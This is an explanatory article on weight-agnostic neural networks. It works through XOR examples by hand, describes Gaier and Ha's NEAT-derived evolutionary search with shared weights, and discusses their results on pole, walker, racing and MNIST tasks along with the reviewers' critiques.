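# Weight-agnostic neural networks and what a network's structure can compute without training

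## What architecture and weights each contribute to a network

A weight-agnostic neural network is wired so that it can perform a task even when every connection has the same arbitrarily chosen number, or weight. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) describes a way to find such networks and reports that they could drive a simulated car, walk a simulated two-legged robot and recognize handwritten digits without training of the individual connections. Usually, engineers choose a network's layout, a learning algorithm sets the weights, and almost everyone looks for the network's abilities in those weights. Weight-agnostic networks raise the question of how much a layout can compute by itself, and whether someone who inspects only the weights, or only the record of how training set them, could miss that computation.

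### A three-unit network worked by hand

A neural network consists of units and of connections that carry signals between them. Each connection multiplies its signal by a number, the weight. A unit adds up the weighted signals that reach it and applies a fixed function, its activation function, to the sum. Many units also receive a constant, which is easiest to picture as one more input that always equals 1, with a connection and a weight of its own. That input is the bias input, and its weight is the bias. A unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ, bias b and activation function f therefore outputs

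f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a very common activation function that passes positive sums through unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A network is feed-forward if its connections form no loops, so signals travel only from the inputs, through any intermediate ("hidden") units, to the output. The architecture consists of the units, the connections between them, and each unit's activation function, but not the values of the weights. Training sets those values.

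Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give a small example that shows all the parts at work. The task is the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their network has two hidden units and one output unit, all three with ReLU:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

Seven connections have nonzero weights. The four from the inputs to the hidden units have weight 1, the bias of h₂ is −1, and the two connections into y have weights 1 and −2.

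| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR. The architecture has contributed something here, because a single unit that outputs 1 when its weighted sum exceeds zero cannot compute XOR with any choice of weights, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Such a unit divides the plane of possible inputs with one straight line, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. The hidden units give (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of values, so one line is then enough.

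### Why training gets the credit

Changing only the two weights into y, from 1 and −2 to 1 and −1, makes the network output 0, 1, 1, 1 for the four rows of the table, which is OR. Changing them to 0 and 1 makes it output 0, 0, 0, 1, which is AND. The wiring and the activation functions are the same in all three cases, so the difference between XOR, OR and AND must come from the weights. Jurafsky and Martin give the weights for their XOR network without training it, but they explain that in real networks a learning algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly measuring the error in the output and adjusting each weight to reduce it.

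In *Exploring Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, a blog post that accompanied Gaier and Ha's 2019 paper, the conventional network for the two-legged walker has 2,760 weights, and a learning algorithm has to find all of them. According to the same post, a conventional network with random weights gets about 10% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, which is about the same as guessing among the ten digits.

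Theory supports the same view. The classic universal approximation theorem, as presented in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guarantees that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) credits Leshno with showing that the activation function must not be a polynomial, a mild condition that ReLU and the other common choices meet. But the theorem does not give the number of units a particular accuracy requires or a method for finding the weights. Because a generic architecture with enough units can approximate nearly any function, its layout contains almost no information about any particular task.

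Even if good weights exist, training may not find them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes between whether a good network exists, whether a training algorithm can find it, and how well it performs on unseen data. The gap between the first two can be wide. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Hanin and Rolnick that a network can typically learn fewer functions from a given starting point than it can express. Engineers do credit architecture here, because a good layout makes good weights easier to find.

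Researchers who automate the choice of layout, a field called neural architecture search, mostly share this attitude. They judge a candidate by how well it performs once trained, and don't claim that it would do the task untrained. Gaier and Ha write that in such work the weights are the solution and the architecture is "merely a better substrate for the weights to inhabit." That description is a little too strong for neural networks in general. The same paper cites work in which convolutional networks, whose wiring suits them to images, did useful image processing with random weights.

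### Four questions about an architecture

"Can this architecture perform the task?" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what happens to the weights. Let A be the architecture, θ the full list of its weights, R(A, θ) its score on a task, and r the score that counts as performing the task. The question can mean at least four different things.

| What happens to the weights | What it takes to answer yes |
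|---|---|
| Someone may choose them freely | R(A, θ) ≥ r for at least one θ |
| All of them equal one shared value w | R(A, (w, …, w)) ≥ r for every w in some wide range |
| Chance sets each one separately | R(A, θ) ≥ r for most random draws of θ |
| Chance sets each one, then someone removes connections or trains the last layer | For most random draws of θ, some choice of connections to keep, or of last-layer weights, brings the score to r |

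Approximation theorems address expressive power, meaning whether an architecture can approximate a given function when its weights are chosen freely. A weight-agnostic network is an architecture that can perform a task when all its connections share a single weight, across a range of values for that weight.

That definition depends on the range of shared weights. For example, a single unit with two inputs and no bias might output 1 when its weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. This unit computes OR for every positive shared weight but always outputs 0 when the weight is negative. Gaier and Ha used the harder range from −2 to 2, which includes both signs, although their architecture search left out values near zero because connections with such weights pass on almost no signal. They also measured average performance over the range rather than requiring a pass at every value, so in practice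 being weight-agnostic is a matter of degree.

Architectures need to be tested over a range of shared weights because one that works at a single value may be useless at nearby values. When Gaier and Ha searched for architectures with every weight fixed at a single value such as 0.7, the search ran faster and gave a better result, but the network failed completely when they changed the value to 0.6. Those architectures seem to have been fitted to 0.7, much as ordinary training fits weights to an architecture.

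### XOR without chosen weights

The textbook XOR network passes the test of expressive power, since it works with the weights above, but it fails the shared-weight test for every value of the weight. If all seven connections, including the bias, have the same positive weight w, the outputs for the four rows are w², 3w², 3w² and 5w². The output is highest for (1, 1), where XOR requires a low output. If w is negative, both hidden units output 0 for all four inputs, so the network also outputs 0.

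A different architecture with the same number of units does better. Let the first hidden unit receive only x₁ and pass its sum on unchanged. Let the second receive only x₂ and reverse the sign of its sum. The output unit adds the two and takes the absolute value. (Gaier and Ha's search could choose from activation functions that included all of these.) With a shared weight w on all four connections,

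y = |w · (w x₁) + w · (−w x₂)| = w² |x₁ − x₂|.

For any nonzero shared weight, the output is zero when the inputs agree and positive when they differ, so this architecture is weight-agnostic for XOR. Both this network and the textbook one need a minus sign. The textbook network has it in the weights −1 and −2, while this one has it in a unit's activation function, which the shared weight does not change.

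The network usually fails to compute XOR when each connection has its own random weight. If p is the product of the two weights on the path from x₁ to the output, and q is the product on the path from x₂, the output is |p x₁ − q x₂|. This is 0 for (0, 0), |q| for (0, 1), |p| for (1, 0) and |p − q| for (1, 1). The output for (1, 1) will almost never be exactly 0, but if any cut-off between "low" and "high" outputs is acceptable, the network computes XOR only if |p − q| is smaller than both |p| and |q|. In half of all draws, p and q have opposite signs and the condition fails. In the other half, the larger product must be less than twice the smaller. If each weight is drawn uniformly from the range −2 to 2, the probability of success is 1/4 − (ln 2)/8, or about 16%.

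This toy network therefore performs the task for every nonzero shared weight and fails for roughly five out of six sets of independent weights. Gaier and Ha's much larger networks behave similarly, working to a useful degree with a shared weight and largely failing with independently drawn ones. On a task that requires swinging up a pole on a moving cart, for instance, the average reward was 515 with a random shared weight and 57 with separate random weights. Gaier and Ha's explanation is that the networks encode relationships between inputs and outputs, which depend little on the size of the weights but a good deal on their consistency, especially in sign. One would expect this from the XOR network, where a difference between two signals remains a difference when both are rescaled by the same factor but becomes a sum when one sign is flipped.

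Gaier and Ha first tried independent weights "and did not have much luck." At one point the simulated poles balanced and the walkers walked, but Gaier and Ha then found that a bug had been giving every connection the same random value, which is how the idea of a shared weight began.

It is less clear how much the weights in such networks can differ from one another. In an experiment on the pole task, Gaier and Ha added random noise to the shared weight, so that the weights varied around a common value, and saw no large difference until the noise became very strong. This fits the toy case, in which the four weights can differ by up to about 40% without harm, as long as their signs agree. But Gaier and Ha tested only one task and say they did not explore the question in depth.

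The phrase "random weights" can mislead readers of this literature. Gaier and Ha's introduction describes networks that work "even when their weight parameters are randomly sampled," and they report MNIST accuracy figures for a "random weight." In both places they mean one random number used for every connection. The survey *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020) more carefully classes the weights of these networks as fixed but not randomized.

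The remaining question is what a network can compute with some help after its weights are drawn at random. One form of help is to train a final layer, called a readout, on top of layers that keep their random weights. This always works in the XOR example if the random weights into the hidden units, u and v, are both nonzero. Training only has to set the two final weights to 1/u and 1/v, which makes the output exactly |x₁ − x₂|.

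The other way to help a random network is to remove some connections and leave the rest unchanged. A supermask is a choice of which connections to keep that makes a random network perform a task. Supermasks require surplus connections, and a network with only four has none, since removing any of them cuts an input off from the output. Suppose instead that the network has twenty copies of each hidden unit, all with separate random weights, and someone may keep one of each kind. Even if the units are paired off one to one in advance, each pair has a 16% chance of working, and the chance that at least one of the twenty works is above 97%.

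What remains after the removal is not weight-agnostic, however. If the pair that was kept is given new random weights, it again works only about one time in six, and the choice has to be made again. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), a study of supermasks in standard image-recognition architectures, makes the same distinction about its own results: the good subnetwork its method finds depends on the random draw of weights.

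## How weight-agnostic networks are found

Gaier and Ha grow networks that start with very few connections, whereas a supermask removes connections from a large random network. They use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate networks, scores them, and fills the next population, or generation, with altered copies of the better ones. Each generation has four steps.

1. Run every network on the task several times, each time with a different shared weight on all its connections.
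2. Rank the networks by their scores and by how few connections they have.
3. Pick parents, favouring those with high ranks.
4. Copy each parent with one random change to its architecture, and go back to the first step with the copies.

No step adjusts the weight of an individual connection.

### What the method takes from NEAT

Much of this method comes from NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an older algorithm that Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in 2002 in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. NEAT evolves the wiring and the weights together. It starts with networks that have no hidden units, adds units and connections at random, and keeps the additions that help. As a first test, they used it to evolve a network that computes XOR. It succeeded in all 100 runs, taking an average of 32 generations and 4,755 networks, and the solutions averaged 2.35 hidden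 units.

Most of the changes NEAT makes are to weights. In the smaller populations, a network had an 80% chance of having its weights altered in a generation, a 3% chance of gaining a unit and a 5% chance of gaining a connection. NEAT also combines pairs of parents. To match the parts of parents that are wired differently, it gives each new connection a serial number when it first appears and treats connections with the same number as the same part. It also divides the population into species of similar networks, and networks compete mainly within their own species. Stanley and Miikkulainen added species because a new unit or connection usually makes a network worse until evolution has tuned its weights, and without protection the addition would die out before then.

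Gaier and Ha keep the small starting networks and the two ways of growing them. They drop all changes to weights, and their description of the search doesn't mention species or combining parents. Species are less necessary here because a new connection has no weight of its own to tune. But a network may still need two or three additions before any of them improves its performance, and Gaier and Ha address this in their ranking rule.

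Gaier and Ha also let evolution choose each hidden unit's activation function from a list of ten, whereas every unit in Stanley and Miikkulainen's experiments used the same steep sigmoid.

### Starting networks and the three changes

A starting network has no hidden units, only a randomly chosen fraction of the possible connections between inputs and outputs. That fraction was half for the pole and racing car tasks, a quarter for the two-legged walker, and 5% for the handwritten digits, where 256 pixels and ten outputs allow more than 2,500 direct connections.

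Each new network differs from its parent by one of three changes:

- **Insert a node.** A new hidden unit, with a random activation function, goes into the middle of an existing connection.
- **Add a connection.** A new connection joins two units that had none between them, as long as it creates no loop.
- **Change an activation function.** A hidden unit gets a new function at random.

Gaier and Ha set the probabilities at 25%, 25% and 50% for all four tasks.

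Inserting a unit disturbs the network more here than in NEAT. NEAT gives the connection into the new unit a weight of 1 and the connection out of it the old weight, so the signal changes little. With a shared weight w, a connection that carried wx is replaced by a path that carries w·f(wx), where f is the new unit's activation function. Even if f returns its input unchanged, the result is w²x, so the signal doubles when w is 2, halves when w is 0.5, and changes sign when w is negative.

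These are the ten activation functions, where z is the sum that reaches the unit:

| Function | Output | Bounded? | If z changes sign, the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z | no | changes sign |
| Invert | −z | no | changes sign |
| Absolute value | the size of z, without its sign | no | stays the same |
| ReLU | z if positive, otherwise 0 | no | goes from positive to 0, or back |
| Step | 1 if z is positive, otherwise 0 | yes | goes from 1 to 0, or back |
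| Sigmoid | a smooth rise from 0 to 1 | yes | becomes 1 minus its old value |
| Tanh | a smooth rise from −1 to 1 | yes | changes sign |
| Sine | a wave, 0 at z = 0 | yes | changes sign |
| Cosine | a wave, 1 at z = 0 | yes | stays the same |
| Gaussian | a bell curve, 1 at z = 0 | yes | stays the same |

An activation function is bounded if its output stays within fixed limits for all z. The last column matters because the search uses both positive and negative shared weights. A unit connected directly to the inputs that applies an absolute value, a cosine or a Gaussian gives the same output for w and −w.

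Gaier and Ha suspect that the variety of activation functions is essential, but they did little to test this. They think ReLUs or sigmoids could have worked in larger networks, and that functions with built-in symmetry or repetition allow more compact ones. They say only that they are "not confident" about linear units alone. A feed-forward network of linear units could not swing up the pole, however it was wired, because it would be a linear controller, and they say no linear controller can do this task.

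*Weight Agnostic Neural Networks on Atari Games* (Mone, 2023), a master's thesis that applied the method to five video games, provides a little outside evidence on the role of activation functions. Of the search settings Mone examined, the probability of changing an activation function had the most influence on performance across the games. This shows that the search is sensitive to how often the functions change, but not that it needs all ten.

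### Why one shared weight makes scoring feasible

In the search, each network runs with shared weights of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and its main score is the average reward over those runs. In the notation of the previous section, the mean performance of an architecture A is

M(A) = ⅙ Σ R(A, (w, …, w)), summed over the six values of w.

Gaier and Ha kept to these six values to reduce the role of chance in comparisons between networks. Other values made little difference. They left out weights above 3 because networks behaved much the same there, presumably because many of the bounded functions were already near their limits. For the digits, each run used 1,000 randomly chosen training images, and the reward also depended on the network's confidence in the right digit.

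Gaier and Ha test each network with a single weight shared by all its connections. They say that giving each connection its own random weight and averaging over many draws is infeasible for all but the simplest networks, because there are too many dimensions to sample. The final network for the pole task has 52 connections, so trying every combination of six values would require 6⁵², or about 3 × 10⁴⁰, runs, compared with six runs for a shared weight.

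That comparison overstates the difficulty somewhat. Estimating an average doesn't require trying every combination, and the error of an average over random draws depends on the number of draws and the spread of the scores, not directly on the number of connections. The difficulty comes mainly from the spread. With independent random weights, the final pole network averaged 57 and a conventional hand-designed network averaged 21. If the spreads that Gaier and Ha report (±121 and ±43) are standard deviations between runs, it would take about 50 runs of each network before the gap was twice its standard error. With a random shared weight, the averages were 515 and 7 and the spreads were much smaller, so a single run of each would normally be enough to show which network was better. The search for the pole network went through nearly 200,000 candidates, most of which must have differed from their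 rivals by far less than these two networks did.

### The ranking rule

Gaier and Ha judge an architecture by its mean performance over the six weights, its best performance at any one of them, and its number of connections. They favor small networks because they want solutions with a short description length, meaning ones that take few bits to specify.

Gaier and Ha favour small networks by ranking on dominance. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion in use and better on at least one. The ranking method they cite, from *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002), puts all the networks that no other network dominates in a first group, then finds the undominated networks among the rest for a second group, and so on. This avoids having to choose the size of a penalty, as they would with the simplest alternative,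 which is to subtract a penalty for each connection from the score. Stanley and Miikkulainen had objected to such penalties because it is hard to know how large they should be, and NEAT relies on its small starting networks instead.

Gaier and Ha apply two criteria at a time:

- In 80% of cases, they rank by mean performance and number of connections.
- In the other 20%, they rank by mean performance and best performance.

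If the first rule always applied, a network with an extra connection and the same mean would always rank below its simpler version, and evolution would struggle to make improvements that take several steps. Because size is ignored in 20% of cases, such networks can sometimes survive. Gaier and Ha don't specify whether the rule is chosen at random once per generation or separately for each network.

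The algorithm then chooses parents through tournaments, each between a few networks drawn at random. According to Mone, the highest-ranked network always wins and becomes a parent, and the algorithm also copies some of the best networks into the next generation unchanged. If tournaments produce the whole next generation, the top network has, on average, about as many offspring as there are networks in a tournament. With 192 networks and tournaments of eight, that is about eight offspring, while a network in the middle of the ranking averages about one-sixteenth of an offspring.

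| Task | Networks per generation | Generations | Tournament size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up | 192 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Two-legged walker | 480 | 2,048 | 16 |
| Car racing | 64 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Handwritten digits | 960 | 4,096 | 32 |

### One generation by hand

XOR is small enough to show a whole generation of the search. Suppose the output unit y always takes the absolute value of its sum, and an output above 0.1 counts as "true." A network's score is the number of rows of the XOR table it gets right, from 0 to 4. The population has five networks, which all connect x₁ directly to y but differ in what they do with x₂.

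| Network | Path from x₂ to y | Connections | Scores at −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | direct | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | through an invert unit | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3.17 | 4 |
| D | through an absolute-value unit | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | through a ReLU | 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

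B computes OR, which differs from XOR only when both inputs are 1. C outputs |wx₁ − w²x₂|. When both inputs are 1, this equals |w − w²|, which is 0 when w is 1 and at least 0.25 at the other five weights. So C computes XOR when w is 1 and OR at the other five.

Suppose the randomly chosen rule uses mean performance and number of connections. A, B and C form the first group because no network dominates them. A has the fewest connections, C has the highest mean, and B has a higher mean than A and fewer connections than C. D comes next, because B has the same mean with one fewer connection, and E comes last. A is in the top group even though it does no better than a network that always answers "false."

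Under the other rule, which uses mean and best performance, C would rank first, B and D would tie for second, and E and then A would follow. This rule would not penalize D for its extra unit, which is useful because changing D's absolute value to an inversion turns it into C.

Now hold five tournaments of two networks each, under the rule that counts connections. Say the draws are A against E, B against D, C against E, C against D, and D against E. The winners are A, B, C, C and D. Each produces one offspring:

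| Parent | Change | Connections | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | add a connection from x₂ to y | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | insert a linear unit between x₁ and y | 3 | 3.17 | 4 |
| C | insert a linear unit between x₁ and y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | change the invert unit to a Gaussian | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | change the absolute value to an inversion | 3 | 3.17 | 4 |

The first of these is B again, and the last is C. B's offspring mirrors C and computes XOR only when the weight is −1. The Gaussian makes C worse because a Gaussian unit outputs 1 when its input is 0, so the network outputs "true" when both of its inputs are 0.

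The third offspring is the network from the previous section, with output w²|x₁ − x₂|. It gets every row right at all six weights. C failed because the signal from x₁ passed through one connection and the signal from x₂ through two, so the first was scaled by w and the second by w². The extra linear unit's only effect is to make the two paths equally long.

A real search differs from this mainly in being larger and having no perfect score at which to stop. Gaier and Ha ran the search nine times for each task. They tested the best network from each run 30 times at each of eight shared weights (the original six plus −1.5 and 1.5). They then chose the network with the highest mean score for detailed study. The scores in their main comparison are therefore from the best of nine runs.

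### Other versions of the search

Gaier and Ha tried several other versions of the search, mostly briefly, and describe them in a supplement to the paper. In one, they fixed the shared weight at 0.7, and the resulting networks worked poorly at other weights. Network C shows the same problem on a small scale. A search that tested only a weight of 1 would accept C, which is simpler than the final XOR network and takes fewer steps to reach, but C computes XOR only when the weight is between about 0.89 and 1.09. By contrast, the networks found by the six-value search worked at weights it had never tried, and they performed best at weights other than those six.

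Noisy scores may only partly explain why the search with independent random weights failed. If each weight in the XOR example is drawn independently from the range −2 to 2, the four-connection network that is perfect with a shared weight averages about 2.8 correct rows out of 4, while the two-connection OR network averages about 2.95. Even with unlimited runs, this version of the search would rank the OR network higher. When the weights differ, the larger network's subtraction no longer works, and its longer paths make it more likely that a signal will be too weak to count. More sampling would therefore not necessarily have fixed the search, though one toy example doesn't show that the pole and walking tasks have the same problem.

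Adding moderate noise to the shared weight made little difference on the pole task. Gaier and Ha expected noise during the search to produce architectures that tolerate more variation, but also to make scores less reliable or require more runs per network. They left it out because they saw no clear benefit, though they call it a logical next step.

Gaier and Ha also varied which connections the search could add. In the web version of the paper, they report that allowing connections between outputs led to a simpler network and a simpler gait for the two-legged walker.

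### How this differs from ordinary architecture search

Ordinary neural architecture search trains each candidate network before scoring it, which takes a lot of computation, although researchers have found ways to reduce the amount. Many recent methods also search only arrangements of components that people designed for a particular kind of data, such as convolutional layers for images. Gaier and Ha cite work in which such components were so effective that even random arrangements of them gave state-of-the-art results.

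Gaier and Ha's search starts from single units and connections, and it replaces the training of each candidate with a few runs. The saving is large because the search for the walker alone went through almost a million candidates. Scoring untrained networks was an older idea. Gaier and Ha credit Hinton and colleagues with an earlier method that evaluated networks by random trials and evolved architectures that were more tolerant of their weights.

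The two approaches can also prefer different architectures for the same task. In the XOR example, an ordinary search that favoured small networks would stop at B, because with its two connections trained to weights of 1 and −1, B outputs |x₁ − x₂|, which is XOR. Gaier and Ha's search tests B only with a shared weight, which makes it compute OR. That search must continue until the architecture itself provides the minus sign, which takes two more units and two more connections.

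## What weight-agnostic networks can do

Gaier and Ha ran the search on three simulated control tasks and on handwritten digits. In a control task, a network receives measurements and outputs commands at every time step, and its score is the total reward for an attempt.

In the pole task, a pole hangs from a cart on a short track. The network takes five numbers as input and pushes the cart left or right. It has to swing the pole upright and keep it there without letting the cart run off the track, and the reward at each step depends on the pole's angle and the cart's distance from the edge. In the walking task, a two-legged robot crosses randomly generated ground. The network receives 24 measurements, including joint speeds and laser readings of the terrain, and controls two hips and two knees. The reward increases with distance, decreases with motor effort and drops sharply if the robot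 falls. In the racing task, the network steers, accelerates and brakes a car seen from above, and the goal is to cover as much of a random track as possible within a time limit.

The racing network takes 16 numbers as input instead of the image of the track. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, produces these numbers by compressing each image. Gaier and Ha trained this encoder beforehand in the ordinary way, and Mone points out that the whole system is therefore not exactly weight-agnostic.

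### Scores on the control tasks

Gaier and Ha tested the best network for each task 100 times under each of four conditions:

- separate random weights, with each connection's weight drawn evenly from the range −2 to 2
- a random shared weight from the same range
- the best shared weight in that range
- trained weights, with a learning algorithm setting each connection individually

They compared it with conventional networks that people had designed for the same tasks.

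| Task | Network | Weights | Separate random | Random shared | Best shared | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | weight-agnostic | 52 | 57 ± 121 | 515 ± 58 | 723 ± 16 | 932 ± 6 |
| Pole | conventional | 71 | 21 ± 43 | 7 ± 2 | 8 ± 1 | 918 ± 7 |
| Walker | weight-agnostic | 210 | −46 ± 54 | 51 ± 108 | 261 ± 58 | 332 ± 1 |
| Walker | conventional | 2,804 | −129 ± 28 | −107 ± 12 | −35 ± 23 | 347 ± 1 |
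| Car | weight-agnostic | 245 | −69 ± 31 | 375 ± 177 | 608 ± 161 | 893 ± 74 |
| Car | conventional | 867 | −82 ± 13 | −85 ± 27 | −37 ± 36 | 906 ± 21 |

With the best shared weight, the networks can do all three tasks, though not well. The pole balances after a few swings, the robot walks effectively but inefficiently, and the car drives wildly and cuts corners. The car averages 608, far below the 900 that counts as solving the racing task. With a random shared weight, the results vary much more between tasks. The pole network keeps more than half of its trained score, while the robot's average drops to 51.

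The conventional networks' low scores with a shared weight mean very little. If all the units in a layer receive the same inputs through the same weight and apply the same function, they all produce the same output. The ten hidden units of the conventional pole network therefore act as one unit that responds only to the sum of the five measurements. In the conventional walker, both hips and both knees get the same command. No such network could do these tasks, however suitable its architecture might be for training. A more informative comparison would use random networks with the same number of connections and the same mix of activation functions as the evolved ones, but Gaier and Ha don't report one. The closest they come is describing an early pole network, from generation 8, that performed poorly at nearly all weights.

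The column for separate random weights does not have this problem, because the conventional network's units have different weights. In that column, the weight-agnostic networks score slightly higher on all three tasks, but none of them succeeds at its task.

Training closes most of the gap between the two kinds of network. The trained weight-agnostic network scores slightly higher than the conventional one on the pole task and slightly lower on the other two, even though the weight-agnostic walker has less than a tenth as many weights as the conventional one. The weight-agnostic walker uses only 17 of its 25 possible inputs (the 24 measurements and a bias), leaving out many of the laser readings and the knee speeds. So an architecture that evolved to work without training also trains well, at least on these tasks.

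Much of the networks' later growth brought only minimal gains, so Gaier and Ha chose simpler networks than the ones in the table for the paper's opening illustration. One of the walkers in their blog post has just 44 connections.

It is harder to judge how much of the racing result is due to the trained encoder. The conventional racing network used the same encoder, plus information from a second trained network that predicted what would happen next. The weight-agnostic network came close to the conventional network's trained score without that second network, but Gaier and Ha did not test a weight-agnostic network without the encoder. Pedersen and Risi (2023) provide some evidence that a trained encoder isn't essential in *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks*. They passed the images through two layers with fixed random weights, then through a network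 whose weights were also random. They tuned only the internal settings of that network's units, and their car's average score was 822. Their networks are not weight-agnostic, though, because they tuned the units to one particular draw of weights.

### How the pole network works

The pole network is small enough for Gaier and Ha to explain. By generation 32 it had two opposing mechanisms. Three invert units, which reverse the sign of the cart's position, push the cart back towards the centre of the track, while a Gaussian unit, which takes how fast the pole is turning as input, pushes it away.

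The simplest wiring that fits this description has three paths from the cart's position x to the output, each through one invert unit, and one path from the pole's angular velocity v through the Gaussian unit. Let G be the Gaussian unit's bell curve. With a shared weight w, the force on the cart is

F = −3w²x + w·G(wv).

At the start the pole hangs still, so G is at its maximum of 1 and the cart accelerates towards one edge. The further the cart goes, the harder the first term pushes it back. The cart slows, which makes the pole swing, and as the pole speeds up, G falls. This weakens the push towards the edge, so the cart slows more sharply and the pole swings faster. The outward push soon collapses, the cart moves quickly back towards the centre, and the pole swings up. If the pole falls again, the cycle repeats.

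The formula also shows why the size of the weight matters so little. The first term contains w², so it points to the centre whether w is positive or negative. The second term changes sign with w, but that only decides which edge the cart heads for first. A network with weight −w behaves as the exact mirror image of one with weight w, and since the track is symmetric, it collects the same reward.

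The size of the weight does have some effect. With the pole at rest, the two forces cancel where the cart is 1/(3|w|) from the centre. That distance is 0.17 for a weight of ±2, 0.67 for ±0.5, and 3.3 for ±0.1. With a very small weight, the cart could run off the track before the centring force stopped it. The output would also be weak, since both terms shrink with w.

Now give each connection its own random weight. The force becomes

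F = −(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃)x + c·G(dv),

where each a and b are the two weights on one of the position paths, and d and c are the weights into and out of the Gaussian unit. The sign of c is still harmless. But the sum in brackets is negative in half of all draws, and the first term then drives the cart away from the centre and off the track. In the other half, the sum may still be too small to hold the cart against the push from the Gaussian unit. The final network has 52 connections and presumably depends on more such balances than this sketch does, which fits the fall in its average score from 515 to 57. The large spread around 57 suggests that a few draws still worked quite well while most earned very little.

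The ability to balance the raised pole emerged later in the search. Some networks began to keep the pole upright for longer, and by generation 128 they could hold it there. Gaier and Ha found that balancing was less reliable than centring and swing-up when the shared weight changed. This matters less than it might seem, because a network that drops the pole swings it up again and attempts to balance it.

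### Handwritten digits

Recognizing digits leaves less room for error, because a network gives one answer per image and cannot correct it. Gaier and Ha straightened the MNIST images and shrank them from 28 × 28 to 16 × 16 pixels. Their network for this task has 1,849 connections.

| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weight-agnostic, random shared weight | 82.0% ± 18.7 |
| Weight-agnostic, several shared weights voting | 91.6% |
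| Weight-agnostic, best shared weight | 91.9% |
| Weight-agnostic, trained weights | 94.2% |
| Linear classifier, trained | 91.6% |
| Small convolutional network, trained | 99.3% |

The spread of 18.7 points suggests that the network gets about 90% right at most shared weights and fails badly at a few, because the spread would be far smaller if most weights gave about 82%. For example, if nine draws in ten gave 90% and the tenth gave 10%, the accuracy of guessing, the average would be 82% and the spread 24 points. A weight drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 also has a one in ten chance of landing within 0.2 of zero, where the network passes on very little signal. This is only a guess at the shape of the results, but if it is right, 82% understates how well the network works at a typical weight.

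The network also makes different mistakes with different shared weights, and no single value is best for every digit. Gaier and Ha therefore ran the same network at a range of weights and had the copies vote on each digit. Voting is almost as accurate as using the best single weight and doesn't require finding it.

The result is modest for image recognition. With its best shared weight, the network does about as well as a linear classifier, which has no hidden units and thousands of trained weights. Even after training, it makes about eight times as many errors as the small convolutional network. Gaier and Ha wrote that matching convolutional networks would have been "an almost embarrassing achievement", given the decades people had spent refining them. Their digit network was also hard to train with gradients, the standard method. Methods that try many sets of weights and keep the better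 ones found better solutions, and Gaier and Ha suspect the unusual mixture of activation functions was the reason.

An accuracy of 91.9% with only one adjustable number is far above chance, and the wiring and activation functions must account for nearly all of it.

### How far the results depend on the run and the weight

The control scores come from the best of nine searches per task, so someone who runs the search once should expect a lower score. Gaier and Ha ran the 100 trials after choosing the best search, so lucky trials during selection do not inflate the scores. They plot the performance of each run's winning network at every shared weight they tested, and they average the runs' results for the best weight, the best quarter of the weights, the best half and all of them. They chose the number of generations so that a majority of runs would converge, which suggests that some did not.

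How a network responds to the sign of the weight matters at least as much as the run that produced it. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, noticed that nearly every network did well either at large weights of both signs or at large weights of only one sign. The walker network worked only with large negative weights. This explains much of the gap between its score of 261 at the best weight and 51 at a random one, and it means "weight-agnostic" describes this network only loosely.

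The mirror argument may explain why the pole network avoids the problem. Pushing left first works as well as pushing right first, so the network can still work when one of its forces changes direction with the sign of the weight. A walker can't, because a command that moves a leg forwards is useless when reversed. For a walker to work with both signs, every path on which direction matters would have to cancel the sign of the weight.

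The same reviewer wondered whether a search at one fixed weight, such as 1, would have produced the same results. The trial at 0.7 suggests that it would have produced a network that scored well at that weight but was not weight-agnostic, since the network from that trial failed at 0.6. Such a network might be enough for someone who only wants a working controller.

The other two reviewers doubted how much the tasks could show. One thought that other evolutionary methods could also solve them with shallow networks, and found it hard to tell whether the performance was "trivial or satisfactory as a proof of concept". This reviewer still raised the paper's score after a second reading because the idea was so original. The third called the method "obviously only applicable to very small problems/networks", asked for a test on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, and wanted to know how many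 of the possible architectures perform well and whether the good ones resemble each other. The published paper includes neither a CIFAR test nor a count of the architectures that perform well. In its summary of the decision, NeurIPS (2019) praised the new search method and the "surprisingly good results" with random weights, citing the roughly 80% on MNIST as its example.

There is no count of how many architectures can swing up a pole with a shared weight. The finding would be much less remarkable if one in a hundred could do it than if one in a billion could. The number of candidates the search tried gives only a rough idea of the proportion, because evolution does not sample architectures at random.

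### Later tests and extensions

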